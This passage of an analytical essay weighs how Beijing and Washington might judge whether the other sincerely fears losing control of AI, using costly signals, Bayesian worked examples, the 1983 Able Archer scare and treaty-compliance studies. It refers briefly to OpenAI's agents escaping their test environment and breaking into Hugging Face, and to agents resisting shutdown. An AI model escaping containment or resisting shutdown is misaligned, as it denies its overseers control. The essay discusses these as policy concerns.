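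DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored Beijing's confidence, and controls then increased. Reportedly, provincial officials began screening the company's potential investors and some employees gave up their passports. If renewed confidence led to the tighter controls, the new rules of 2026 could reflect pride in Chinese models more than fear of them.

The same rule is therefore better evidence of fear when Beijing feels weak. Suppose that in a given year 80 per cent of governments that fear runaway AI would tighten their rules, while unconcerned governments would do so 30 per cent of the time when they felt weak and 70 per cent when they felt strong. If an analyst initially put the probability that a government sincerely feared runaway AI at 40 per cent, tightening would raise it to 64 per cent in a weak year but only to 43 per cent in a strong one. These numbers are invented, but an analyst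 who ignored China's confidence would overestimate how strongly the 2026 rules indicate fear.

Singer and Sheehan's account is hard to test against recent events. They point out that since 2025 Chinese AI has looked strong while the economy has looked weak, and these conditions push policy in opposite directions, so almost any mix of policies would fit the account. In April 2026, for example, the CAC relaxed most of its draft rules on AI companions but tightened protection for children, and in October the commerce ministry proposed its export controls.

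The party's confidence also explains some rules better than others. A party that feels strong has an obvious interest in controlling what chatbots say, who owns AI companies and where their engineers travel, but no special ideological reason to make developers prove they can shut down an agent that resists. If the mandatory agent standard includes such a requirement, confidence alone would not explain it well.

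### American rules

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order came closer to addressing loss of control than most Chinese rules. It required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of safety tests, and the dangerous abilities it listed included evading human control through deception. But it gave officials no general power to stop a training run. Donald Trump cancelled the order, but this is weak evidence of what he believes about AI, because new presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders. His failure to replace it with another binding rule on the subject is more informative.

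In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets the order as a response to the models' hacking abilities, which would mean it was about misuse at least as much as loss of control.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, addresses loss of control more directly. The companies promised to monitor their models' alignment during training and after release, and to make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Unlike the CAC's generative AI rules, this would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. Each company is also to have an internal team that checks these controls and an outside auditor, both reporting to a board committee.

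Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it has no legal force and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner. The government gave up nothing by signing, and the accord would have been convenient for a White House that wanted to avoid regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

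Federal action since then has mostly been organisational. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is due to report by about the beginning of February 2027, but its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law. The force could recommend this for the promises about monitoring and hacking, which, if enacted, would be Washington's first binding rule aimed at loss of control since Biden's ended. California has a law on frontier models, but an analyst in Beijing should treat it as evidence about California rather than the federal government.

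### Acts that would be hard to fake

The sacrifices that would most clearly signal a government's sincerity are halting a leading company's training run because the model might escape, or letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory. Neither Beijing nor Washington is known to have done either. China hasn't even proposed placing its own independent monitors inside AI companies. British researchers tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, but not as part of an inspection that Beijing had agreed to host.

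Neither government can plausibly claim that it never intervenes against its own industry, because both have interfered with valuable companies for other reasons. Beijing stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its strongest models on national security grounds, and later lifted the restriction, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a Vietnamese report.

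That record makes the absence of a halt somewhat more informative, especially in China, where the state intervenes more freely. The absence is still limited evidence of insincerity. Few sincere governments would stop training their best model while a rival continued, and Beijing may believe that no Chinese model is yet dangerous enough to require a halt. The largest Chinese training runs have used only about a fifth of the computing power specified in the ministry's threshold.

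Less dramatic acts would also be hard to explain without some fear of losing control. Beijing could extend its binding rules to experiments inside laboratories and refuse to register any model that fails CAICT's tests for deception. Washington could require companies by law to report every escape from a test environment, and give CAISI the power to delay a release. These steps would slow domestic companies without helping censors or hurting the rival.

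## Intelligence reporting and the Soviet war scare of 1983

Laws, budgets and speeches contain only what a government was willing to let foreigners read. Intelligence agencies try to obtain the rest, for example by intercepting a minister's calls or recruiting an official who attends closed meetings. If two members of China's Politburo privately told each other that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of an AI system, that would be much better evidence of fear than Xi Jinping's speeches, because they would not have staged the conversation for foreigners.

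### What secret sources add

A government that knows its calls are being tapped can stage a conversation for the listeners. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Verania sincerely fears runaway AI, and then intercepts a call in which two Veranian ministers discuss that fear. If 30 per cent of sincere governments and 5 per cent of insincere ones would produce such a call, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the probability that Verania is sincere rises to 80 per cent. If staged calls raised the figure for insincere governments to 20 per cent, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the probability would rise only to 50 per cent.

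Private remarks can mislead even when nobody planted them. An official may exaggerate a danger to get a bigger budget, or play it down to please a superior. A spy usually sees only one part of a government, so an accurate report from one ministry may be a poor guide to what the leaders think.

American officials with access to secrets have both underestimated and overestimated other countries' nuclear plans. Fuhrmann's draft conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes a secret State Department telegram from July 1972 which reported that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons. India was already preparing a nuclear test, which it carried out two years later. In October 2002 a top secret American estimate wrongly stated that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

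Secrecy also limits who can use the evidence. An agency that published an intercepted call would reveal the wiretap, so outsiders usually learn at most the agency's conclusion.

### What American agencies have published

In their unclassified Annual Threat Assessment, the American intelligence agencies don't say whether Beijing sincerely fears losing control of AI, either in the China chapter of the 2025 edition or in the AI and China sections of the 2026 edition.

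The 2025 chapter is about rivalry and misuse. In the *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the agencies judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They expected China's military to use language models to create fake news and imitate real people. Their closest reference to AI safety was a sentence noting that China had announced initiatives to win support for "its vision of AI governance". They did not say whether that vision came from concern about AI or a wish for influence.

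Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that AI was a "major subtheme" of the 2026 edition. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that it was "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". A Chinese analyst could count this as a stated American concern, though hardly any government would disagree with it. The agencies again wrote that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

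The agencies do report other Chinese fears. In the 2026 edition they judged that Chinese officials "probably fear" that Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, would make Washington more willing to attack in a crisis. They may have left out Chinese fears of AI because they had no good evidence, because the evidence was classified, or because they concentrated on direct threats to the United States over the next year, so the omission is not evidence either way about what Beijing believes.

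The 2026 edition used information available up to 14 March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The next edition would be a natural place to assess Chinese fears. But Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has publicly rejected a pause, so analysts who concluded that Beijing sincerely wanted mutual restraint would be giving their director unwelcome news.

### What leaders and agencies pay attention to

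A president might not be persuaded by good secret evidence even if an agency had it. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions in three cases:

- Jimmy Carter's administration and the Soviet Union, as relations collapsed in the late 1970s
- Ronald Reagan's administration and the Soviet Union, as the Cold War ended
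- Britain and Nazi Germany before the Second World War

The study drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews. Under the theory of costly signals, leaders and agencies should both have watched for actions that required a sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or cutting an arsenal. Yarhi-Milo found only mixed support for this. Leaders often relied on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies relied on the adversary's military inventory, which they had spent years learning to count.

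Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to explain away its reassuring acts, even those that require sacrifice, as tricks or responses to economic trouble. If China halted a training run, the American officials who most distrust it might therefore doubt that it feared losing control of AI.

The study doesn't show which method works better, because it doesn't test whether anyone judged the adversary correctly. All three cases also concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, so Chinese leaders may judge Washington differently.

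Neither habit is a good way to find out whether a government believes AI could escape human control. A president who meets Xi may form a strong impression of whether he is trustworthy, but Xi can be trustworthy and still think that runaway AI is forty years away. Xi may also have delegated the subject to people the president never meets.

An agency that counts chips and computing centres will learn how much AI China can build. It may not learn whether the government fears losing control of AI, because a frightened government that was racing might build as many as an unconcerned one. Better evidence of fear, such as engineers practising how to shut down a rogue AI agent, is scarce and mostly indoors, where satellites can't see it.

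Fuhrmann found further reason to doubt that observers respond to costly signals. The same nuclear plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, just as the same computing centre can serve a cautious or a reckless AI programme. Fuhrmann studied countries that could have built nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 and tested three signals of their intentions: publicly promising to build a bomb, joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and investing heavily in nuclear energy.

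In a simple comparison, countries that had joined the treaty were about 40 per cent less likely to face threats or attacks from others. After Fuhrmann accounted for other causes of conflict, such as geography and past disputes, none of the three signals had a statistically significant effect. Countries led by former rebels did face significantly more disputes, which suggests that others judged a country's intentions partly by its leader's background.

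Fuhrmann inferred governments' beliefs indirectly, from whether they started disputes. A government convinced that its neighbour wanted a bomb might still avoid a dispute for fear of provoking it. Even so, the result suggests that if a government makes an expensive gesture on AI, its rival may not treat the expense as evidence.

### The war scare

In the early 1980s, American analysts had to decide whether Soviet leaders really feared a nuclear attack by the West, as they claimed. Soviet leaders had a motive to exaggerate because they were running a long propaganda campaign against new American missiles. The missiles, which one Soviet commander called a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple", were due to arrive in Western Europe in November 1983.

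Other events that year made the fear more plausible. In March, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, apparently after mistaking it for a spy plane. In October the United States invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island where communists had just seized power.

The KGB was developing Operation RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers and their East European allies were to watch for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike, such as arrangements to evacuate senior officials.

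From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised launching nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops invaded West Germany, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe and then on the Soviet Union. Soviet planners had some reason to suspect a trick, because their own war plans often used exercises to hide preparations for an attack. The Soviet Union had done this in 1968, before sending troops into Czechoslovakia.

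Soviet forces went on higher alert during the exercise, and the authorities suspended air traffic, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Soviet alert ended when the exercise did.

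### Two American verdicts

In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation" with the United States. The agencies read Soviet military activity as a controlled show of strength rather than preparation for war. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later said that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans".

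Reagan was less sure. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack them. Documents posted by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, show that he later wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to "go face to face" with them to find out. He was looking for the kind of personal impression that Yarhi-Milo found leaders prefer, while his analysts examined what Soviet forces had done.

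Perroots became convinced that the two sides had narrowly avoided war, and said so in a letter shortly before he retired in January 1989. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, then reviewed the records and interviewed American and British officials. In a secret report of February 1990, the board criticised the earlier analysts for playing down the danger. It found "a genuine belief" among important Soviet leaders that the United States was seeking a military superiority that might lead to a sudden missile attack. It also concluded that Washington "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

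The alert and the suspended flights influenced the board. So did Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, who reported in early 1984 that Moscow had been afraid. The board was more cautious about Able Archer itself, writing that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack and that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

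The National Security Archive, which spent 12 years getting the report released, considers it the strongest evidence that the danger was real. Sceptics had argued that Able Archer 83 was too routine to frighten anyone. In reply, the Archive (2013) published records showing that the exercise had at least four features that earlier ones lacked. These features make a Soviet misunderstanding more plausible, but they don't show that one occurred.

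### The historians who doubt it

Several historians, including Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and Beatrice Heuser, reject the idea that Able Archer nearly caused a war. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies to make the same case, and argues that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983. If so, it could hardly have alerted Moscow, as the board believed it had.

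The link between RYaN and Able Archer depends almost entirely on Gordievsky. He said he had seen urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November, but could not remember which. Miles points out that none of the KGB documents Gordievsky smuggled out connects the two, and that four books often cited as evidence contain versions of his recollections. An analyst should count those books as one witness, as with Tretyakov's story about nuclear winter. Gordievsky also worked in London, so he could report what KGB headquarters told its officers abroad but not what the Politburo thought.

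Doubters also point out that senior Soviet officials told interviewers Able Archer never came to the top leaders' attention, and that otherwise candid Soviet memoirs don't mention it. Russian accounts instead treat the shooting down of the airliner as the most dangerous moment. Some officials might omit an episode in which they had panicked, but it is harder to explain why so many would.

Miles's most interesting evidence is a private conversation from July 1981. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and soon to lead the Soviet Union, told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start" one. He said Americans were not building factories and palaces to destroy them. He had no Western audience to impress, so the remark is good evidence of what he believed at the time. But he made it more than two years before Able Archer, and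 he may have wanted to reassure an ally.

The KGB's own files have never been generally open to scholars, and East German and Czechoslovak records may not show everything Moscow knew, because the KGB didn't always trust its allies.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether Soviet leaders feared that the United States might one day strike first. There is fairly good evidence that some did, including the board's findings and Andropov's earlier worries about Western leaders. The second is whether they thought Able Archer was that strike. Apart from Gordievsky's account, the main evidence is the alert, and a cautious army might raise its alert level during any large enemy exercise. The third is whether they prepared to strike first themselves. Miles finds no Soviet evidence that they did.

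The 1984 estimate may therefore have been right that Soviet leaders did not expect war soon, even if the agencies paid too little attention to a slower and more general fear. An analyst could make the same mistake about China by showing that Beijing doesn't expect to lose control of AI this year and concluding that it isn't worried at all.

### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

In 1983 Washington knew it was not planning an attack, so it only had to find out whether Moscow believed otherwise. It could calm a mistaken fear by changing its own behaviour, for example by scaling down an exercise. With AI, nobody knows whether the fear of losing control is mistaken. The feared system might also come from the frightened government's own laboratories, in which case nothing its rival did would remove the danger.

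Fear of a missile attack was also easier to detect than fear of losing control of AI would be. Soviet commanders who expected an attack would have moved aircraft and dispersed troops, and American agencies had spent decades learning to detect such movements. Officials who feared an AI system might cancel an experiment or disconnect the system from the internet. Satellites would probably miss these steps, though a source inside the laboratory could report them.

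The consequences of a mistake also differ. Perroots could treat the Soviet alert as a sign of real fear without giving anything up, because leaving American forces at normal readiness was safe whether or not Moscow was afraid. A government that believed a rival's feigned fear of AI and slowed its own programme could lose its lead. The lesson many readers draw from 1983, that it is safer to assume a rival is really afraid, therefore applies to low-risk precautions such as an incident hotline but not to restraint that could sacrifice a lead.

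Historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack during one week in November 1983, even after four decades and with access to defectors' testimony and the archives of several collapsed governments. The Chinese and American governments will have to judge each other's fear of AI without most of that kind of evidence, and probably within a few years.

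## How often words and conduct have diverged on other dangers

An analyst with so little evidence about a rival's fear of AI has to rely heavily on the starting probability that the rival means what it says. The 40 per cent used in the worked examples is invented. Nobody has counted how often governments' stated concern about AI differs from the concern their conduct shows, but researchers have compared words with conduct on other subjects, and their results give some idea of a base rate.

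### Human rights treaties

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared treaty membership with conduct in 166 countries over nearly forty years. The study covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and the share of women in parliament.

In a simple comparison, countries that had ratified a worldwide treaty usually had slightly better records than those that hadn't. On a scale measuring torture from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant), members of the UN torture convention averaged 2.70 and non-members 2.76. Hathaway then allowed for war, wealth, democracy, population and each country's record in the previous year. After that, ratifying a treaty was not reliably associated with better conduct across all countries, and for several treaties it was associated with worse conduct. Among full democracies, however, ratification tended to be associated with better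 practices.

Hathaway argues that a government that ratifies a treaty declares a public position as well as accepting a legal duty. If other countries reward the position and seldom check the prisons, the government can enjoy the reward without changing anything. Hathaway named China, Mexico and Turkey among the ratifiers with well-documented abuses. The United States ratified the torture convention in 1994, and the CIA waterboarded prisoners after 2001.

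These results don't prove that treaties make governments crueller. Hathaway acknowledged that governments with bad records may be more eager to ratify, and that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined. The political scientist Beth Simmons later argued that human rights treaties help most in countries moving towards democracy, where citizens can use them in court and in protests.

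Article 21 of the torture convention offers a particularly useful comparison for judging promises about AI. A government that accepts this optional article lets other members file complaints against it. The table gives Hathaway's figures for countries that were at least moderately democratic.

| Torture rating | Had joined the convention | Had accepted complaints under Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 49% | 42% |
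| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (rampant) | 51% | 2% |

For an analyst deciding whether a country belonged in the top row or the bottom one, its membership of the convention would have a likelihood ratio of 0.49 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.96, which makes it almost useless as evidence. Its acceptance of Article 21 would have a ratio of 0.42 ÷ 0.02, or 21. Including the countries in between would give a smaller ratio, but the contrast would remain. The AI summit declarations resemble the convention without Article 21, because no signatory agreed to face complaints or inspections.

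### Easy promises

Some scholars of international law are more optimistic, because governments keep most of their treaties even when nobody enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that observation but thought it showed mainly that governments choose easy treaties. They compared the optimists to a school board member whose district cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. At concerts, her district's orchestras seem to make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that made no cuts, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, though her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

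Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done anyway. Many of the treaties that governments have complied with were shallow. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze American land-based missile launchers at the existing number. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70 per cent. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging gases before ratifying the treaty that restricts those gases.

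By contrast, the great powers' 1922 Washington naval treaty was ambitious, and several of them broke it. The United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit. According to a historian quoted by Downs and colleagues, Japan violated the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely".

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes attribute most treaty breaches to vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and a breach of that kind is little evidence of insincerity. Governments have also kept some demanding treaties without much enforcement, such as the one that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Downs and colleagues suspect that the fall of the Soviet system made such cuts easier than they looked. But the two governments signed that treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed, so this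 explanation is not wholly convincing.

### Who signs

If governments mostly sign treaties that require what they already intended to do, the treaties may contribute little to their later compliance. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this using data on up to 133 members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 1967 to 1997. Under Article VIII of the IMF's rules, members can promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, so much of the improvement came before the promise.

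An earlier study by Simmons found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein adjusted for reasons to sign that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economics. After this adjustment, the effect was 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost zero after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that von Stein had changed several other things in the analysis besides adjusting for selection. When they removed only that adjustment, the estimated effect rose from about 13 points to 16, so selection explained little of the gap between the studies. They then compared signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed and got results close to the original ones. They also pointed out that a government may remove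 restrictions early because it is preparing to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible.

Von Stein's conclusion is the more encouraging one for someone judging sincerity. A signature is good evidence of what a government already wanted if the treaty mainly keeps out the unwilling, but if the treaty mainly changes behaviour, a government may comply to protect its reputation without sharing the belief behind the rule. The IMF could keep out the unwilling because it pressed countries to lift their restrictions before they signed. A pact on AI could do the same by admitting only governments that already required their laboratories to report escapes. None of the summit declarations had such a condition.

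### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which came into force in 1975. At about the time it joined, its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while it developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people.

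In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it, and the Biological Weapons Convention didn't provide for inspections. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked downwind of a military laboratory.

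Soviet leaders did not mean to keep their promise. They may still have feared biological weapons, since some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that Washington was cheating too. Similarly, a government could secretly build dangerous AI because it was terrified that a rival would build it first. Discovering the project would show that the government had lied about its restraint, but its professed fear might still be real.

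### Climate pledges

Governments' failure on climate change is much more public. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The UN's latest Emissions Gap Report, summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), compares that aim with their promises and actions.

The world would have to cut its emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to return to 1.5°C of warming by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot. National pledges add up to a cut of 11–15 per cent, at most a third of what is needed. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, while fully delivering the pledges and then continuing with similar efforts would lead to 2.6°C. Most of the shortfall is therefore between governments' published goal and their published pledges.

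The gap between climate pledges and policies seems to have narrowed since 2025, mainly because the UN dropped the American pledge from its calculations after the United States left the Paris Agreement. American emissions rose more than any other country's in 2025, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, and Donald Trump has called climate change a hoax. The US government's words now match its conduct more closely, but its conduct has not improved, so an analyst who measured only the gap between them would mistake this for progress.

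### Telling concealment from shortfall

Secrecy is the clearest difference between the two cases. The Soviet Union gave its weapons programme a civilian front, whereas the UN can calculate climate shortfalls from published plans and emissions data. Secrecy is harder to interpret in AI, because companies and armies hide much of their work anyway. But it would be revealing if a government hid something it had promised not to do, such as a training run above an agreed limit.

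Another difference is that a government that means what it says, but finds full action too burdensome, will often take partial action. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints the UN's summary, cites evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, though by far less than the goal requires. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept expanding its germ-weapons programme after it signed the ban. A government frightened of AI may still race to develop it, so partial action there means taking precautions that would barely slow it down.

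An analyst can also watch what a government does when keeping its word becomes cheaper. Solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. This is limited evidence of concern about the climate, because a government that didn't care about the climate would want cheap electricity too. The test works best when the cheaper measure has no other use. Suppose engineers found an inexpensive way to shut down an AI agent that was resisting them. The hypothetical Verania could no longer use cost as an excuse for not requiring its laboratories to install it. Adopting cheaper tests for ordinary errors would be weaker evidence of concern, because Verania might only want better products.

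The Soviet Union fails this test too, though less clearly. Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, which gave Moscow less need for its own. But Soviet officials who thought the renunciation was a trick would have believed that restraint put them at as much of a disadvantage as before.

### Companies' safety commitments

The closest record on AI concerns companies, whose conduct is only indirect evidence of what their governments believe. Concordia AI found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The other ten may have run tests and kept the results private, so the figure measures only disclosure.

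At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models before the Paris summit the following February. Four more joined later. By late 2025 METR, an American group that tests AI models, had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, was not among the 12.

The two percentages don't show that Western companies are more than twice as honest. A framework describes what a company intends to do, while an evaluation result is evidence that it did something. Many of the Chinese developers had also never signed the Seoul commitments, so they didn't break them by staying silent.

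The Seoul figure also has the problem that von Stein found in Article VIII. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, so this part of the commitment required little new from them. Without those three, 9 of the remaining 17 signatories had published a framework, or 53 per cent. Even that figure covers only publication, while the signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Abandoning a profitable model for that reason would be much better evidence of sincerity than publishing a framework.

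### What a base rate can't settle

Known deceptions are a biased sample of all deceptions. If 100 governments make a promise, 20 secretly break it and outsiders catch 5 of them, a count of proven cheats puts the cheating rate at 5 per cent instead of 20. A researcher who starts from famous scandals would overestimate the rate, because historians write books about Biopreparat but not about the many countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention and built no such weapons.

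Deception is also easier to detect in some countries than in others. American journalists, courts and congressional committees expose official lies that might stay hidden in China, so equal numbers of known deceptions would not mean the two governments were equally honest. Defectors and then the collapse of the state exposed the Soviet programme, but a rival cannot count on either.

None of these dangers closely resembles loss of control. A government that tortures prisoners usually expects to benefit, and the harm from a country's emissions is gradual and falls largely on other countries. A runaway AI system might quickly harm the government that built it, which is a reason to expect a government's words and conduct to diverge less. But scientists disagree much more about runaway AI than about global warming, so a government can more easily persuade itself that its project is safe.

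For these reasons no single percentage carries over to AI. An analyst can try a range of starting probabilities, say from 20 to 60 per cent, and see how much the choice matters. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, like the speech in the earlier example, would leave the probability of sincerity between 23 and 64 per cent. Evidence with a ratio of 21, the same as for accepting Article 21 in the comparison of the best and worst records on torture, would leave it between 84 and 97 per cent.

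## Mirror imaging and wishful thinking in Western assessments of China

Analysts who have no reliable base rate for how often governments mean what they say about AI tend to start from their own country, which they know best, or from what they hope is true. Both habits distort Western judgements of China, and either can make Beijing look more or less sincere than it is.

Mirror imaging is the assumption that the people being studied think like the analyst. *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis*, an encyclopaedia article, calls it the most common trap that comes from an analyst's personality. An American who fears runaway AI may assume that Chinese leaders must fear it too, since they can read the same research, while one who is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) may assume that Beijing must be racing as well.

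Wishful thinking is judging a claim more probable because one wants it to be true. People who want an agreement with China have a reason to believe that Beijing fears losing control of AI. People who want a race have a reason for the opposite habit, worst-case thinking, which is judging the most threatening explanation to be the most likely.

Knowing a lot about China does not prevent these errors. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects essays first written for CIA analysts. In its foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, warns that analysts often fit new information into what they already believe instead of using it to test those beliefs. Experts do this as much as anyone, and their confidence can make the result worse.

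Robert Jervis found the same habit among statesmen. In 1950 American leaders had no plan to threaten China after conquering North Korea, and thought this was obvious to everyone. According to Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, they did not realize that Beijing feared such a threat, and China entered the war. An American official who knows that an AI safety proposal isn't a trap may similarly overlook how much it looks like one to Beijing.

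Jervis also described "motivated" errors, which survive because they are useful. In the 1930s the British overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25. The estimate suited supporters of appeasement because it made war look unbearable, but it also helped their opponents portray Hitler as aggressive and justify rearmament, and nobody produced a competing estimate. Agreement between American hawks and doves on a claim about Chinese AI is likewise weak evidence for the claim if it suits them both.

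### Whether China is racing to AGI

Western analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the same Chinese policies. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* cites the State Council's August 2025 AI+ programme as evidence that Beijing has written AGI into its national targets. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published a month after the programme came out, called the idea of a race misleading and recommended that Washington take up China's "strong appetite for cooperation".

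The programme's best-known targets are for how widely people use AI. A country can put agents in every factory without trying to build AI smarter than any human, though a focus on applications doesn't rule out that ambition. CSET agreed that China was ahead in spreading AI through society but denied that China had played down AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing mainly on efficiency and adoption, though the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. Asking whether China is in "the" race assumes that it wants what American laboratories want.

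The companies' views may also be changing. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He suspects that Chinese developers now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If so, they could be racing without sharing many American researchers' fear of the race.

Some Westerners suspect that Beijing's emphasis on applications hides a secret AGI programme. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military complex may conceal a data centre. Webster admits that there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that Beijing would hide any. That is true, but it only explains why evidence might be missing, and missing evidence can't make a secret programme more likely. Suppose an analyst puts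 the chance of a secret programme at 10 per cent, and thinks such a programme would leave no public trace 80 per cent of the time. Finding no trace should lower the estimate to about 8 per cent.

The worst-case view of China has also been commercially useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies used the race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered*. None of this shows that China isn't racing, just as a government with a motive to feign fear may still be afraid.

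*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. People who know little about China often rely on this argument. Many of those who made it to Thompson began by saying that they weren't China experts.

### MIRI's promising signals

MIRI's campaign for international limits on AI gives it a reason to find Chinese partners. The table sorts the twelve items in MIRI's July 2026 memo by speaker, forum and subject.

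| Speaker | Forum | Do the quoted words concern loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Yes |
| Vice premier Ding Xuexiang, 2025 | Davos | No, reckless competition |
| Xi Jinping, 2024 | Meeting with Joe Biden | No, command of nuclear weapons |
| UN ambassador Zhang Jun, 2023 | UN Security Council | Yes |
| Premier Li Qiang, 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | No, global governance |
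| Foreign ministry, 2023 and 2025 | International initiatives | No, global governance |
| Bletchley signatories, 2023 | Summit in Britain | No, safe and responsible AI |
| CnAISDA and Andrew Yao, 2025 | Website and press | Yao's do |
| Zeng Yi, 2023 | UN Security Council | Yes |
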